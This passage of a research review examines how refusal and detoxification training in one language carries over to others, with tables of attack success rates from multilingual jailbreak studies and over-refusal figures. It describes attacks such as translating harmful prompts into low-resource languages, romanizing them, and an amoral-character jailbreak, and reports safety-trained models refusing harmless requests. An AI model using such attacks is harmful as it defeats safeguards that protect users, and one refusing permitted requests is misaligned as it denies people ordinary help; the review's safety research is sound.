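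The published figures are also inconsistent in places. The original 8B Llama fails on 2.25% of Polish prompts in one table and 13.21% in another. The English-only 70B model has an unsafe-answer rate of 0.05% in English, which is impossible with 1,400 prompts because a single unsafe answer would be 0.07%. Some of the figures may come from a different version of the test set. These problems don't undermine the large effects, but they are another reason not to rely on differences of one or two percentage points.

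All four mixtures left the 8B model safer in the low-resource languages than Meta's original, which failed on 18.49% of the prompts in those languages. Part of this advantage probably comes from how closely the test resembles the training data. Meta trained its model for a much wider range of requests and without RefusEU.

Neuwinger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that English-only refusal training transfers unevenly. This claim fits the 70B model well, but in the 8B model no language was above 6.2% after English-only training.

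### Refusals in the wrong language

A refusal protects the public in any language, but a Slovak user may not understand one written in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore also measured language consistency, the share of answers in the language of the prompt. It stayed close to 100% for the 70B model after almost every kind of training, but not for the 8B model. The table shows the 8B model's language consistency and its scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many languages.

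| Model | 8B consistency, high-resource | 8B consistency, low-resource | Global MMLU, 8B | Global MMLU, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 100% | 100% | 53.5 | 73.4 |
| Refusals removed | 97% | 84% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| English only | 87% | 49% | 52.4 | 72.9 |
| High-resource only | 92% | 69% | 52.3 | 72.7 |
| All but English | 76% | 64% | 52.2 | 72.9 |
| Balanced | 67% | 70% | 52.0 | 72.7 |

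The consistency averages come from the paper's figures for each language, because two of its printed averages do not match them.

After English-only training, the 8B model answered only 23% of Slovak prompts in Slovak and 41% of Czech prompts in Czech. Including a language in the training data did not reliably make the model answer in that language. The balanced mixture included 2,889 French refusals, yet the model trained on it answered only 22% of French prompts in French. The model trained on the high-resource mixture, which included the same French pairs, answered 97% of French prompts in French.

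This could partly explain why English-only training looks so good in the small model. If the 8B model learned to switch to a stock English refusal when a question in any language looked dangerous, it would have a low attack success rate without having learned to refuse in Slovak. The 70B model stayed in the user's language, so it had no such shortcut.

A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. If every answer in the wrong language was safe, all the unsafe answers were in the language of the prompt, and their share among those answers is

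$$\frac{\text{ASR}_l}{\text{language consistency}_l}.$$

For Slovak after English-only training, this gives 3.63 / 0.234, or about 15.5%, close to the 70B model's 13.5%. Averaged over the six low-resource languages, it gives 7.7% for English-only training and 8.6% for the balanced mixture, so English-only training would have almost no advantage left. The assumption may be wrong, since a model can also give a harmful answer in the wrong language. The paper does not report attack success separately for answers in the right language.

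GPT-OSS-20B, a widely used model, shows the same behavior. It had the lowest attack success rate of the released models in the study, at about 1%, but it nearly always refused with the same short English sentence. Only about 1% of its answers to harmful German prompts were in German.

### Knowledge and ordinary tasks

Training on refusals hardly changed the Global MMLU scores. Compared with the starting models, no average fell by more than 0.4 points and no single language's score fell by more than 0.8. In the 8B model, the earlier removal of refusals had lowered the scores more than any of the four training runs did.

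However, a multiple-choice test does not measure whether a model still helps with ordinary requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore wrote 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and had another model grade from 1 to 5 how well each answer fulfilled the task. In the low-resource languages, the 70B model scored 4.15 before training and 3.48 after English-only training. The balanced mixture, which had the best safety record, lowered the score most, to 3.31. In Latvian, the model trained on that mixture scored 2.58.

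The order was different in the 8B model, which scored 1.71 after balanced training and 1.14 after English-only training. The original 8B Llama scored only 2.67. For these languages, the small models gave better answers when a separate model translated the task into English and the answer back.

Over-refusal could explain part of the decline, because RefusEU contains no harmless prompts. A model trained only on refusals has no examples of prompts it should answer, and refusing a harmless task such as rephrasing a sentence would get the lowest grade. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless tasks, so the decline may also have other causes, such as answers in the wrong language. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on both harmful and harmless prompts, its over-refusal still rose from 2.7% to 19.8% on their HarmBench set.

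### Number of languages and number of examples

Unlike the English-only mixture, the balanced mixture covers twelve languages, but it also has twelve times as many examples. Since every run made three passes through its data, the balanced runs also trained for roughly twelve times as long. The 70B model's better results could come from the additional languages, the additional refusal training, or both.

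Two further runs would have separated the explanations. One would have used 34,668 English pairs, as many as the balanced mixture. If it had matched the balanced result, a developer could use more English data instead. The other would have split 2,889 pairs among the twelve languages, about 240 each, to test whether a few hundred examples per language are enough to match the balanced result.

The high-resource mixture offers a partial answer, because it increases the amount of data without adding any of the six low-resource languages. With six times as much data as English only, the 70B model's failure rate in those languages fell from 9.06% to 5.18%. The balanced mixture doubles the data again. If the rate had kept falling at the same pace with each doubling, it would have reached

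$$5.18\% \times \left(\frac{5.18}{9.06}\right)^{\log 2 / \log 6} \approx 4.2\%.$$

The actual rate was 0.77%, which suggests that data in the low-resource languages helped more than the same amount of additional data in other languages would have. But a trend through two training runs is a weak basis for prediction, and the 8B model doesn't show this pattern, since its low-resource rate was higher after the balanced mixture than after the high-resource one.

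Both starting models had refused harmful requests after Meta's safety training, and removing that behavior may have left much of the underlying knowledge in place, such as which requests are dangerous and how to phrase a refusal in Czech. If so, the 2,889 English pairs may only have taught the models to use that knowledge again, and a model without earlier safety training could need far more. The study was a good way to compare mixtures from a common starting point with very high failure rates, but it doesn't show how many examples a developer would need for a newly pre-trained model.

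### English and Italian data in small models

Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, compared English-only training with training on English and Italian. They used supervised fine-tuning on several small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Before this training, most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English.

The results were much less encouraging than those from RefusEU. English-only SFT sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Adding Italian data did not reliably help, and bilingual SFT repeatedly did worse than the other remedies Wu and Brandao tried. Careful instructions in the prompt, which need no training, were generally effective.

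In RefusEU, by contrast, the Italian failure rate was low even with English-only training, which brought it down to 2.86% in the 8B model and 3.65% in the 70B model. Balanced training brought it down to 2.43% and 0.86%, respectively.

The training method may explain some of this difference. In the detoxification experiments, too, English DPO helped models that English SFT made worse. The starting models also differed. Krasnodębska and colleagues' models complied with most harmful requests, so almost any refusal data would help, whereas Wu and Brandao's already had some safety training, which further SFT can disturb. Wu and Brandao's results show that adding a language to the training data does not guarantee more safety in that language.

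### Twenty thousand English safety examples in Qwen3-8B

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, avoided the problem of earlier safety training by starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained. They trained two versions of it on the same 60,000 general instructions, divided equally among English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. One version also received 20,000 English safety examples, which taught it to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that look dangerous. The control version instead received 20,000 more general instructions in the six languages.

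Because the total amount of data is the same, any difference between the two versions must come from those last 20,000 examples. This is a cleaner comparison than RefusEU offers, but Yoon and colleagues used it to study how much safety training reduces the quality of answers to harmless requests.

The test used prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer from the versions trained with and without safety data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred the version without safety data. A value of 50 means no preference, and a higher value means that safety training made the answers less helpful. The last column gives the same measure for Alibaba's released Qwen3-32B, compared with a copy without its refusals.

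| Language | Qwen3-8B, with and without English safety data | Released Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |

Korean is missing because the small models often produced broken Korean text.

The English safety data made answers to these prompts less helpful in English but not in the other four languages. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model, having learned safety behavior only in English, often failed to apply it in other languages. If so, answers in Thai stayed as helpful as before because the safety training had less effect in Thai, which also means it protected Thai speakers less.

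The figures do not fully support this explanation. If the English safety data had no effect on Thai, the judge should have preferred each version about half the time, but it preferred the one with safety data about 60% of the time. Perhaps the examples of answering harmless requests that sound alarming carried over to Thai better than the refusals did. The answers in the safety data may also have been more detailed than those in the general instructions they replaced, which would make the model more helpful in every language.

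The small model, whose safety data were all in English, treated Chinese prompts like Vietnamese and Arabic ones. Alibaba's released model treated them almost like English ones. Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to Alibaba's intensive safety training in Chinese. If they are right, safety data in a language can make a model treat sensitive prompts in that language much as it treats English ones, including the loss of helpfulness. The two models also differ in size and in nearly everything else about their training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

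Other model families show the reverse pattern. In Gemma-3-27B, safety training reduced helpfulness by an average of 19 points more in other languages than in English. In Qwen2.5-72B, the difference was 11 points.

Yoon and colleagues did not test the two Qwen3-8B versions on harmful requests, so the experiment provides no attack success rates. They also did not train a third version with the 20,000 safety examples spread over all six languages. That version would have shown what non-English safety data adds when the total number of examples stays the same.

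## Which training languages help which others

The four RefusEU mixtures show that English refusals can protect speakers of other languages, but not whether French or Polish refusals would have done the same. To find out, researchers have to keep the amount of data fixed, change the training language and test all the other languages after each run. One experiment has done this with refusals and another with toxic text, with conflicting results for English as the training language.

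### One training language at a time in RefusEU

Krasnodębska and colleagues started from the 8B Llama model without refusals and trained a separate copy on each of RefusEU's eleven non-English languages. With the English-only run, this makes twelve models, each trained on 2,889 pairs in one language. Testing each model in all twelve languages gives a matrix of 144 attack success rates. The table shows the rates for seven of the languages, in percent.

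| Trained on ↓, tested in → | English | French | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 4.29 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 2.04 | 2.41 | 6.16 |
| French | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 2.26 | 1.85 | 7.30 |
| Spanish | 6.61 | 5.93 | 0.79 | 1.93 | 6.03 | 7.60 | 23.75 |
| Portuguese | 5.29 | 5.79 | 2.07 | 4.86 | 6.41 | 7.81 | 26.07 |
| Polish | 12.00 | 6.29 | 4.71 | 5.29 | 3.43 | 5.60 | 19.64 |
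| Czech | 10.50 | 6.50 | 5.14 | 5.36 | 3.88 | 1.24 | 18.82 |
| Latvian | 35.00 | 12.29 | 26.07 | 22.07 | 33.00 | 23.89 | 8.07 |
| No safety training | 74.71 | 49.71 | 73.46 | 70.21 | 78.96 | 58.79 | 53.89 |

Each row shows how well data in one language protects the others. After training on Latvian, for example, the model still complied with 35.00% of harmful English prompts and 33.00% of Polish ones. Each column shows which training data work for a given language. The last column, for example, shows that a developer without Latvian data could protect Latvian speakers far better by training on English (6.16% compliance) or French (7.30%) than on Spanish (23.75%). The diagonal shows results for training and testing in the same language.

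The starting rates in the bottom row matter when comparing columns, because they differ between languages. Training on Latvian data cut the rate by slightly more than half in both English, from 74.71% to 35.00%, and German (not in the excerpt), from 26.18% to 11.34%.

The next table summarizes all twelve runs. Its last column gives the attack success rate of Meta's original 8B model, before anyone removed its refusals.

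| Training language | Same language | Average of the eleven others | Original Llama in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 2.7 | 0.60 |
| French | 1.14 | 3.7 | 1.55 |
| German | 1.21 | 6.2 | 0.65 |
| Polish | 3.43 | 8.6 | 2.25 |
| Czech | 1.24 | 8.9 | 12.95 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 8.9 | 2.90 |
| Italian | 4.71 | 11.4 | 2.85 |
| Slovenian | 1.57 | 11.6 | 33.65 |
| Slovak | 5.00 | 11.7 | 12.15 |
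| Portuguese | 4.86 | 12.1 | 3.55 |
| Lithuanian | 4.96 | 16.0 | 15.40 |
| Latvian | 8.07 | 22.0 | 34.55 |

English and French data protected the other languages best, and Lithuanian and Latvian data protected them worst. But even Latvian data lowered the average in the other eleven languages from about 60% to 22%, so data in every language substantially protected the rest.

For each test language, the best training data from another language were English or French. English data beat the language's own data in seven of eleven cases, including Polish and Latvian. Most of these leads are under two points, so another set of runs might reverse some of them. The English figures are low, but as described earlier, this small model often answered in the wrong language after English-only training.

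Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the full matrix only on the 8B model. The ranking of languages might be different for the 70B model, since English data alone protected Slovenian far less in that model than in the 8B one.

### Do related languages help each other more?

The paper concludes that safety transfers better between related languages. Its evidence is that pairs such as Polish and Czech, or Spanish and Portuguese, have similar failure rates whatever the training language. After training on German data, for instance, the failure rate was 2.89% in Polish and 2.61% in Czech.

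This similarity is weak evidence, because unrelated languages show it too. The Polish and Czech columns have a correlation of 0.95 across the ten other training languages, and the same calculation for Polish and English gives 0.93. Most columns are correlated because English data work well for nearly every language and Latvian data work badly for nearly all of them.

A better test first allows for these general differences. Suppose that the failure rate in language *j* after training on language *i* is

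$$\text{ASR}_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + e_{ij},$$

where *m* is the overall average, *a<sub>i</sub>* depends only on the training language and *b<sub>j</sub>* only on the test language. The remainder *e<sub>ij</sub>* is negative when language *i* helps language *j* more than their averages predict. A least-squares fit to the 132 cells off the diagonal gives some large remainders for related languages. Lithuanian data left Latvian 11 points below the prediction, and Latvian data left Lithuanian 9 points below. Portuguese data did 8 points better than predicted in Spanish, and Spanish data did 4 points better in Portuguese.

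The evidence for Polish and Czech, the paper's other example, is less clear. Czech data did 4 points better than predicted in Polish, but Polish data helped Czech no more than predicted. The twelve combinations of Slavic languages average 1.5 points better than predicted. For the Romance languages, the average difference from the prediction is zero, partly because French data left 13.36% in Italian, nearly 10 points more than predicted.

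Training on a related language seems to help for some pairs, but relatedness matters less than the choice of training language. Lithuanian is Latvian's closest relative in the dataset, yet the Latvian rate after training on Lithuanian data was 13.79%, about twice the rate after training on English or French data.

### Detoxification with 300 sentences per language

Beniwal and colleagues found that English was one of the weaker training languages for detoxification. They trained four multilingual models with supervised fine-tuning on 300 neutral sentences in one of nine languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish or Ukrainian. The models then completed toxic sentences in every language, and Perspective API scored the completions for toxicity. The nine languages use six scripts, whereas all of RefusEU's languages use the Latin alphabet.

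Perspective API does not support Amharic or Ukrainian, so the table uses only the other seven languages. It shows how many points average toxicity fell on a 100-point scale, including in the training language. Negative numbers mean toxicity rose.

| Training language | Aya Expanse 8B | Aya 23 8B | BLOOM 7.1B | mT5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10.4 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 14.7 |
| German | 9.3 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 14.6 |
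| Arabic | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Russian | 0.5 | −1.8 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| English | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 14.7 |
| Chinese | −8.2 | −9.9 | 5.3 | 14.6 |
| Hindi | −9.6 | −3.6 | −3.5 | 14.9 |
| Average toxicity before training | 23.1 | 23.0 | 19.9 | 24.5 |

Beniwal and colleagues conclude that training on Indo-European languages worked better than training on others in all four models. They attribute this to script similarity and each language's share of the pre-training text.

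The figures do not support the conclusion that Indo-European languages are better training languages well. Hindi, an Indo-European language, was the worst training language in two of the models. In BLOOM, Arabic and Chinese did slightly better on average than the five Indo-European languages. In mT5, the training language made almost no difference. The pattern holds only in the two Aya models, where it depends on Spanish and German.

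Neither script nor pre-training share explains the position of English, which uses the Latin script and makes up a large share of most pre-training data. Pre-training share explains the results for BLOOM even less well, since German and Russian were among its best training languages although its developers listed neither as a pre-training language.

The results for individual language pairs are also hard to explain by script. In Aya Expanse, training on German sentences lowered toxicity by 17.2 points in Hindi but only 2.7 in German, and training on Spanish sentences lowered it by 16.2 points in Hindi and 8.4 in Spanish. If the models were learning to avoid toxic text in the training language and then applying this to other languages, we would expect the largest effect in the training language. Perhaps the training changed the models' style or the language they wrote in. Beniwal and colleagues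 measured toxicity and perplexity but not the language of the output.

After training on Spanish, Aya Expanse's average perplexity rose from 36 to 121, so some of the fall in toxicity may come from less coherent text. After training on German, perplexity fell to 21, so the German result is more convincing.

Chinese and Hindi data failed in a different way. Training Aya Expanse on Chinese sentences raised its toxicity in Chinese by 15.3 points, and training it on Hindi sentences raised its toxicity in Hindi by 6.8 points. Because the models did not become safer in the language they were trained on, these runs cannot show whether safety learned in Chinese or Hindi carries over to other languages. RefusEU is more informative because training on each language greatly reduced harmful answers in that language.

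English data transferred poorly to the other languages. It lowered English toxicity by 1.8 points in Aya Expanse and 6.8 in Aya 23, but toxicity in the other six languages rose by an average of 2.6 and 2.1 points, respectively. These figures use corrected column headings. Some of the paper's tables have them one place off, which can make English data seem to have raised toxicity in English.

The most obvious reason English did so much better in RefusEU is that RefusEU used DPO rather than SFT. DPO and SFT also had opposite effects in the detoxification experiments described earlier, so the best training language for one method may be a poor choice for the other.

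### Predicting transfer from sentence retrieval

Li and colleagues found that a simple test of the model, done without any safety training, partly predicts which other languages will benefit from detoxification training in English.

The test measures whether a model represents a sentence and its English translation in similar ways. Li and colleagues took 200 toxic prompts that exist in all the languages and recorded the model's internal vector for each one at every layer. For each prompt in another language, they then searched the 200 English prompts for the one with the most similar vector. The search succeeds if it finds the translation. Bilingual sentence retrieval accuracy is the success rate, averaged over the model's *L* layers:

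$$R_l = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j\ \text{sim}\left(h^{k}_{l,i},\, h^{k}_{\text{en},j}\right) = i\right].$$

Here *h*<sup>k</sup><sub>l,i</sub> is the vector for prompt *i* in language *l* at layer *k*, and the bracket equals 1 when the best match is correct. Random guessing would be correct 0.5% of the time.

In mGPT, languages with higher retrieval accuracy also had larger percentage reductions in toxicity after English DPO, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.59 in the smaller BLOOM model, 0.66 in the larger one and 0.78 in Llama 2. The squared correlations imply that retrieval accuracy accounts for 35% to 61% of the variation in these reductions between languages. The estimates are imprecise because they cover only 16 languages besides English, and the 95% confidence interval for the mGPT correlation runs from about 0.37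 to 0.90.

There is a good reason to expect some relationship. Suppose that a training step on an English prompt, with internal vector *x*<sub>en</sub>, lowers the activation of a neuron with key vector *k*. Gradient descent changes *k* by a multiple of the input, so Δ*k* = −*c* *x*<sub>en</sub> for some positive number *c*. For a prompt in language *l* with vector *x<sub>l</sub>*, the neuron's input then changes by

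$$\Delta k \cdot x_l = -c\,(x_{\text{en}} \cdot x_l).$$

If the Spanish translation of the prompt has almost the same vector as the English original, the training step on English lowers the neuron's activation almost as much in Spanish. If the Korean translation's vector is at right angles to the English one, the step doesn't change the activation in Korean. Real training changes every layer at once, but the same reasoning applies to any weights that multiply the model's internal vectors.

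The correlation between retrieval accuracy and toxicity reduction could have another cause. In mGPT, seven Romance and Germanic languages had both the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest reductions in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also have the least text in mGPT's pre-training data. A difference between these two groups, such as the amount of pre-training text, could produce most of the correlation even if retrieval accuracy and toxicity reduction were unrelated within each group.

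Neplenbroek and colleagues reproduced the correlation in only some of their models. They found that a language's share of the pre-training data predicted transfer better than sentence similarity did. A possible explanation is that more text in a language brings the model's representations of that language closer to its English ones, and that retrieval accuracy measures this closeness only roughly.

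Both studies used only English training data, so they show which languages benefit from it, but not whether retrieval between, say, Czech and Slovak would predict how well Czech data protect Slovak speakers. RefusEU's matrix would be a good way to test this.

### Family, script and the amount of text

Languages closely related to English mostly use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of text online. Developers have also done more safety training in these languages, and language models write better training data in them. A ranking of languages by transfer could reflect any of these advantages. Existing experiments rule out some simple explanations, but none isolates a single cause.

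Neither script nor broad language family can explain the differences in RefusEU, because all twelve languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet. Results differed even within the Romance branch, where French data left an average of 3.7% in the other languages, compared with 11.4% for Italian and 12.1% for Portuguese.

The mGPT results suggest that the amount of pre-training text in a language matters more than its script or family. Czech is an Indo-European language in the Latin alphabet, like Spanish, but it improved about as little as Hindi, Korean and Arabic. Like those three, Czech makes up a small share of the pre-training data.

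Data quality may also differ between RefusEU's languages, because a model wrote the questions separately in each one. The audit described earlier rated the French and Latvian pairs equally, so its ratings do not explain why French data worked so much better. However, the auditor read the answers in machine translation, which can make clumsy Latvian look fluent.

Earlier safety training is another possible explanation for RefusEU's ranking. The languages in which Meta's original model was safest are mostly those whose data best protected the other languages. The rank correlation between the last two columns of the summary table is 0.85, or 0.73 with the paper's other Polish figure for the original model. Perhaps English and French pairs mainly restored refusal behavior that Meta had trained well in those languages, and Latvian pairs had less to restore. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across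 Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) gives some support to this idea, reporting that internal signals for refusal carry over well from languages in which a model is already safe and poorly from those in which it isn't. But Meta's model was probably safest in the languages with the most pre-training text, so the effect of earlier safety training is hard to separate from that of pre-training share.

Script is the easiest factor to isolate, because some languages have two. Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other without changing a word. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to test Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. He used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into thousands of features of which only a few are active at a time. He then compared the sets of active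 features, *A* and *B*, for two sentences:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The score is 1 when the two sets of features are identical and 0 when they share nothing. The same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.58 on average, although the two versions share no tokens. Unrelated sentences in the two scripts scored 0.28. A sentence and its paraphrase within one script scored about 0.54, so changing the script altered the features no more than changing the wording did. The overlap between scripts grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

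If training acts on these shared features, teaching a model to refuse in Latin script should largely protect users who write in Cyrillic. Karne compared 30 sentences and did no safety training, so he did not test this prediction. Serbian is also an easy case because both scripts are common and he kept the token counts of the two versions similar. Models often split text in rarer scripts into many more tokens.

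*The Latin Substrate* (2026) gives a reason to expect some advantage for the Latin alphabet. When models convert text between scripts, they often pass through a Latin-script version in their intermediate layers, even when neither the input nor the output is in Latin letters.

But rewriting a language in Latin letters does not make models safer in it. In *BanglaShield* (2026), six language models used as safety classifiers labeled 47.0% of harmful Bangla prompts as safe when the prompts were in Bangla script and 63.4% when they were in Latin letters. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models that can call tools accepted more harmful requests in Hindi and Chinese when the text was converted to Latin letters. Igbo, which already uses the Latin alphabet, had one of the largest safety gaps in the same study.

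These tests do not isolate script either. Models have probably seen much less Hindi in Latin letters than in its usual script, and people spell romanized Bangla in many ways, so converting text to Latin letters also makes it less familiar. Serbian avoids most of this problem, but no published study appears to have trained a model on refusals in one script of a language and tested it in the other. Such an experiment would not need a translator, because a program can convert Serbian refusals between alphabets.

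## Experiments that vary the amount of safety data

RefusEU has 2,889 refusals in each language, and every run that trained on only one language used all of that language's refusals. The results therefore can't show whether 300 Slovenian refusals would have protected Slovenian speakers nearly as well, or whether 10,000 would have protected them better. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of safety examples in one language and measure harmful answers at each level.

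Several studies from 2023 to 2025 varied the amount of safety data. A few hundred English safety examples made models without safety training much safer. In ChatGPT, which already refused most harmful requests, training that included about 15 refusals per language closed more than half of the average gap. But none of the studies varied the number of refusals in one language while keeping everything else the same.

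### A few hundred examples in English

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained three early open models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety prompts came from a collection of human attempts to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 rewrote these attempts as instructions and wrote safe answers, mostly refusals.

The table shows the results for LLaMA 7B. The last column is the share of ordinary requests for which ChatGPT preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

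| Safety examples added | Share of training data | Main effect on safety | Preferred on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions | 30.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | Harm scores begin to fall | 31.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | Harm scores much lower | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | Harm scores much lower | 30.8% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | Exaggerated caution on more than half of a set of harmless prompts | 33.0% |

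Bianchi and colleagues conclude that 500 to 1,000 safety examples are enough to reduce harm substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns. Adding safety examples also increased the total amount of training data, but by no more than 10%, so this probably matters little.

Adding safety data hurt the model only on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. With 2,000 safety examples, the model treated more than half of these prompts as unsafe. The test had only 50 such prompts, so the exact rate is uncertain, but over-refusal rose with the amount of safety data. Scores on ordinary requests did not reveal the problem.

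The wording of the examples mattered as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on the original questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", instead of the rewritten instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." These models complied more often with malicious instructions. If safety training carries over incompletely between two phrasings of the same English request, the number of examples in another language is a poor guide to safety unless they cover the ways people phrase requests in that language.

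### Ten languages at once in ChatGPT

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied the share of safety data in a multilingual training set. They had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the prompts in English and to an average of 10.19% in the other nine languages. The rate in Bengali was 28.25%.

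The Self-Defence method has a model generate its own training data. The English set contained 50 pairs of requests and answers, of which 15 were harmful requests with safe answers and 35 were ordinary requests with helpful ones. ChatGPT translated these into nine other languages, for a total of 500 pairs. After three passes through this data, the model's average unsafe rate in those nine languages was 3.95%.

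We can use these figures to estimate how much of the gap closed. Before training, the average gap was 10.19 − 0.63 = 9.56 points. The English rate can't be lower than zero, so the gap after training was at most 3.95 points, and the share closed was

$$C \geq 1 - \frac{3.95}{9.56} \approx 59\%.$$

This is a large effect for so little data, but ChatGPT already refused nearly all of these requests in English. The new examples may mainly have extended that behavior to other languages, whereas Bianchi and colleagues had to teach it from scratch.

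Deng and colleagues then repeated the training with different shares of harmful requests in the data. They tested each model on a sample of harmful prompts, both alone and combined with a jailbreak, which was an English instruction to play an amoral character. They also tested the models on two standard multiple-choice tasks, XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and X-CSQA (common sense). The second column of the table assumes that the total number of training pairs stayed at 500.

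| Harmful requests in training data | Harmful requests per language | Safe answers, plain prompts | Safe answers, with jailbreak | XNLI accuracy | X-CSQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 82.3% | 37.0% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| 30% | 15 | 93.0% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| 70% | 35 | 95.3% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| 100% | 50 | 97.7% | 83.7% | 23.3% | 47.2% |

The remaining answers were either unsafe or invalid, meaning irrelevant or incoherent, so these figures do not translate directly into attack success rates.

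The first 15 examples per language produced most of the improvement on plain prompts but none on jailbreak prompts, where the safe rate did not rise until there were 35 examples per language. Even for a single model, the number of examples needed per language therefore depends on which attacks the developer wants to stop.

In the main experiment, training on the 30% mixture lowered the unsafe rate on jailbreak prompts from 80.92% to 60.00%. The row without harmful requests suggests that the harmful requests in the training data may have had little to do with this improvement. A model trained on ordinary requests alone did slightly better on jailbreak prompts than one trained on the 30% mixture. It answered 37% of a sample of these prompts safely, while ChatGPT answered only about 18% of the full set safely before any training. However, the sample had only 30 prompts per language and may have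 been easier than the full set.

At higher doses, each added refusal also replaced an ordinary example. The last row has 50 refusals per language and no helpful answers, so its high safety could come from the added refusals or from the loss of helpful answers. The model trained only on refusals got 23.3% on XNLI, where random guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%. This suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Deng and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness partly to the short, uninformative refusals in the data. They did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

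All ten test languages were in the training data, and the amount of safety data changed in all of them at once. The results therefore can't show whether safety in Bengali improved because of the Bengali examples or the examples in the other nine languages.

### The same refusals with more or less ordinary data

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) also compared different shares of safety data, using far more examples. They trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. For each language, they took 100 harmful prompts written by native speakers and had a language model write many variants of them. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer.

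The three mixtures are labeled 0%, 15% and 100% safety, but their sizes suggest that the 15% and 100% mixtures contain the same safety data. If so, the experiment tests only two amounts of safety data, one of which is zero.

| Mixture | Total examples | Safety examples | Safety examples per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% safety | About 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% safety | 35,457 | Probably 5,457 | About 910 |
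| 100% safety | 5,457 | 5,457 | About 910 |

The safety-only set has 5,457 examples, and the 15% mixture has 35,457. Since 5,457 is 15.4% of 35,457, going from 15% to 100% appears to remove 30,000 ordinary examples without adding any safety examples. The comparison shows how ordinary data dilute a fixed amount of safety data, and only the step from the 0% mixture changes the number of safety examples.

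The results for the 15% mixture still show what roughly equal amounts of safety data did in six languages. The test used English prompts and their translations into the other five languages. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, before training, after SFT on the preferred answers, and after a further round of DPO.

| Language | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Reduction from SFT |
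|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.2% | 11.5% | 11.6% | 69% |
| Russian | 28.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 58% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 12.9% | 12.6% | 57% |
| Spanish | 33.5% | 15.6% | 15.1% | 54% |
| French | 31.8% | 15.5% | 18.4% | 51% |
| Hindi | 26.9% | 14.2% | 15.5% | 47% |

The model became much safer in every language, but the average rate in the other five languages went from 7.1 points below the English rate before training to 2.5 points above it after SFT. If this result holds for other models, training on the same number of examples in every language won't make them equally safe in all of those languages.

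Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that their methods particularly help languages with little text in the pre-training data. They base this on a different test, in which native speakers wrote separate prompts for each language. On these prompts, harm fell after SFT and DPO by 72% in Hindi and 79% in Arabic but by only 32% in French. On the translated prompts, which contain the same requests in every language, the same training reduced harm by 43% in Hindi and 69% in English. The larger Hindi improvement may therefore come from the prompts the Hindi speakers wrote.

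The number of training examples means little without a description of the data and the training method. With the number held constant in the experiment, SFT on answers chosen at random from each pair left an average harm rate of 21.0%, compared with 13.6% for SFT on the preferred answers and 22.4% for DPO without prior SFT. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a similar result from general preference training in Hindi, where 40,000 quality-filtered translated examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

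GPT-4 may also have underestimated how often the models gave harmful answers. On a sample of prompts and answers, it rated 30.8% of the starting model's answers harmful, compared with 11.2% after SFT. Human annotators rated 56.7% harmful before SFT and 25.6% after. Both sets of ratings show a large improvement, so the finding that SFT reduces harmful answers is well supported, but the rate that remains may be about twice as high as the one in the table.

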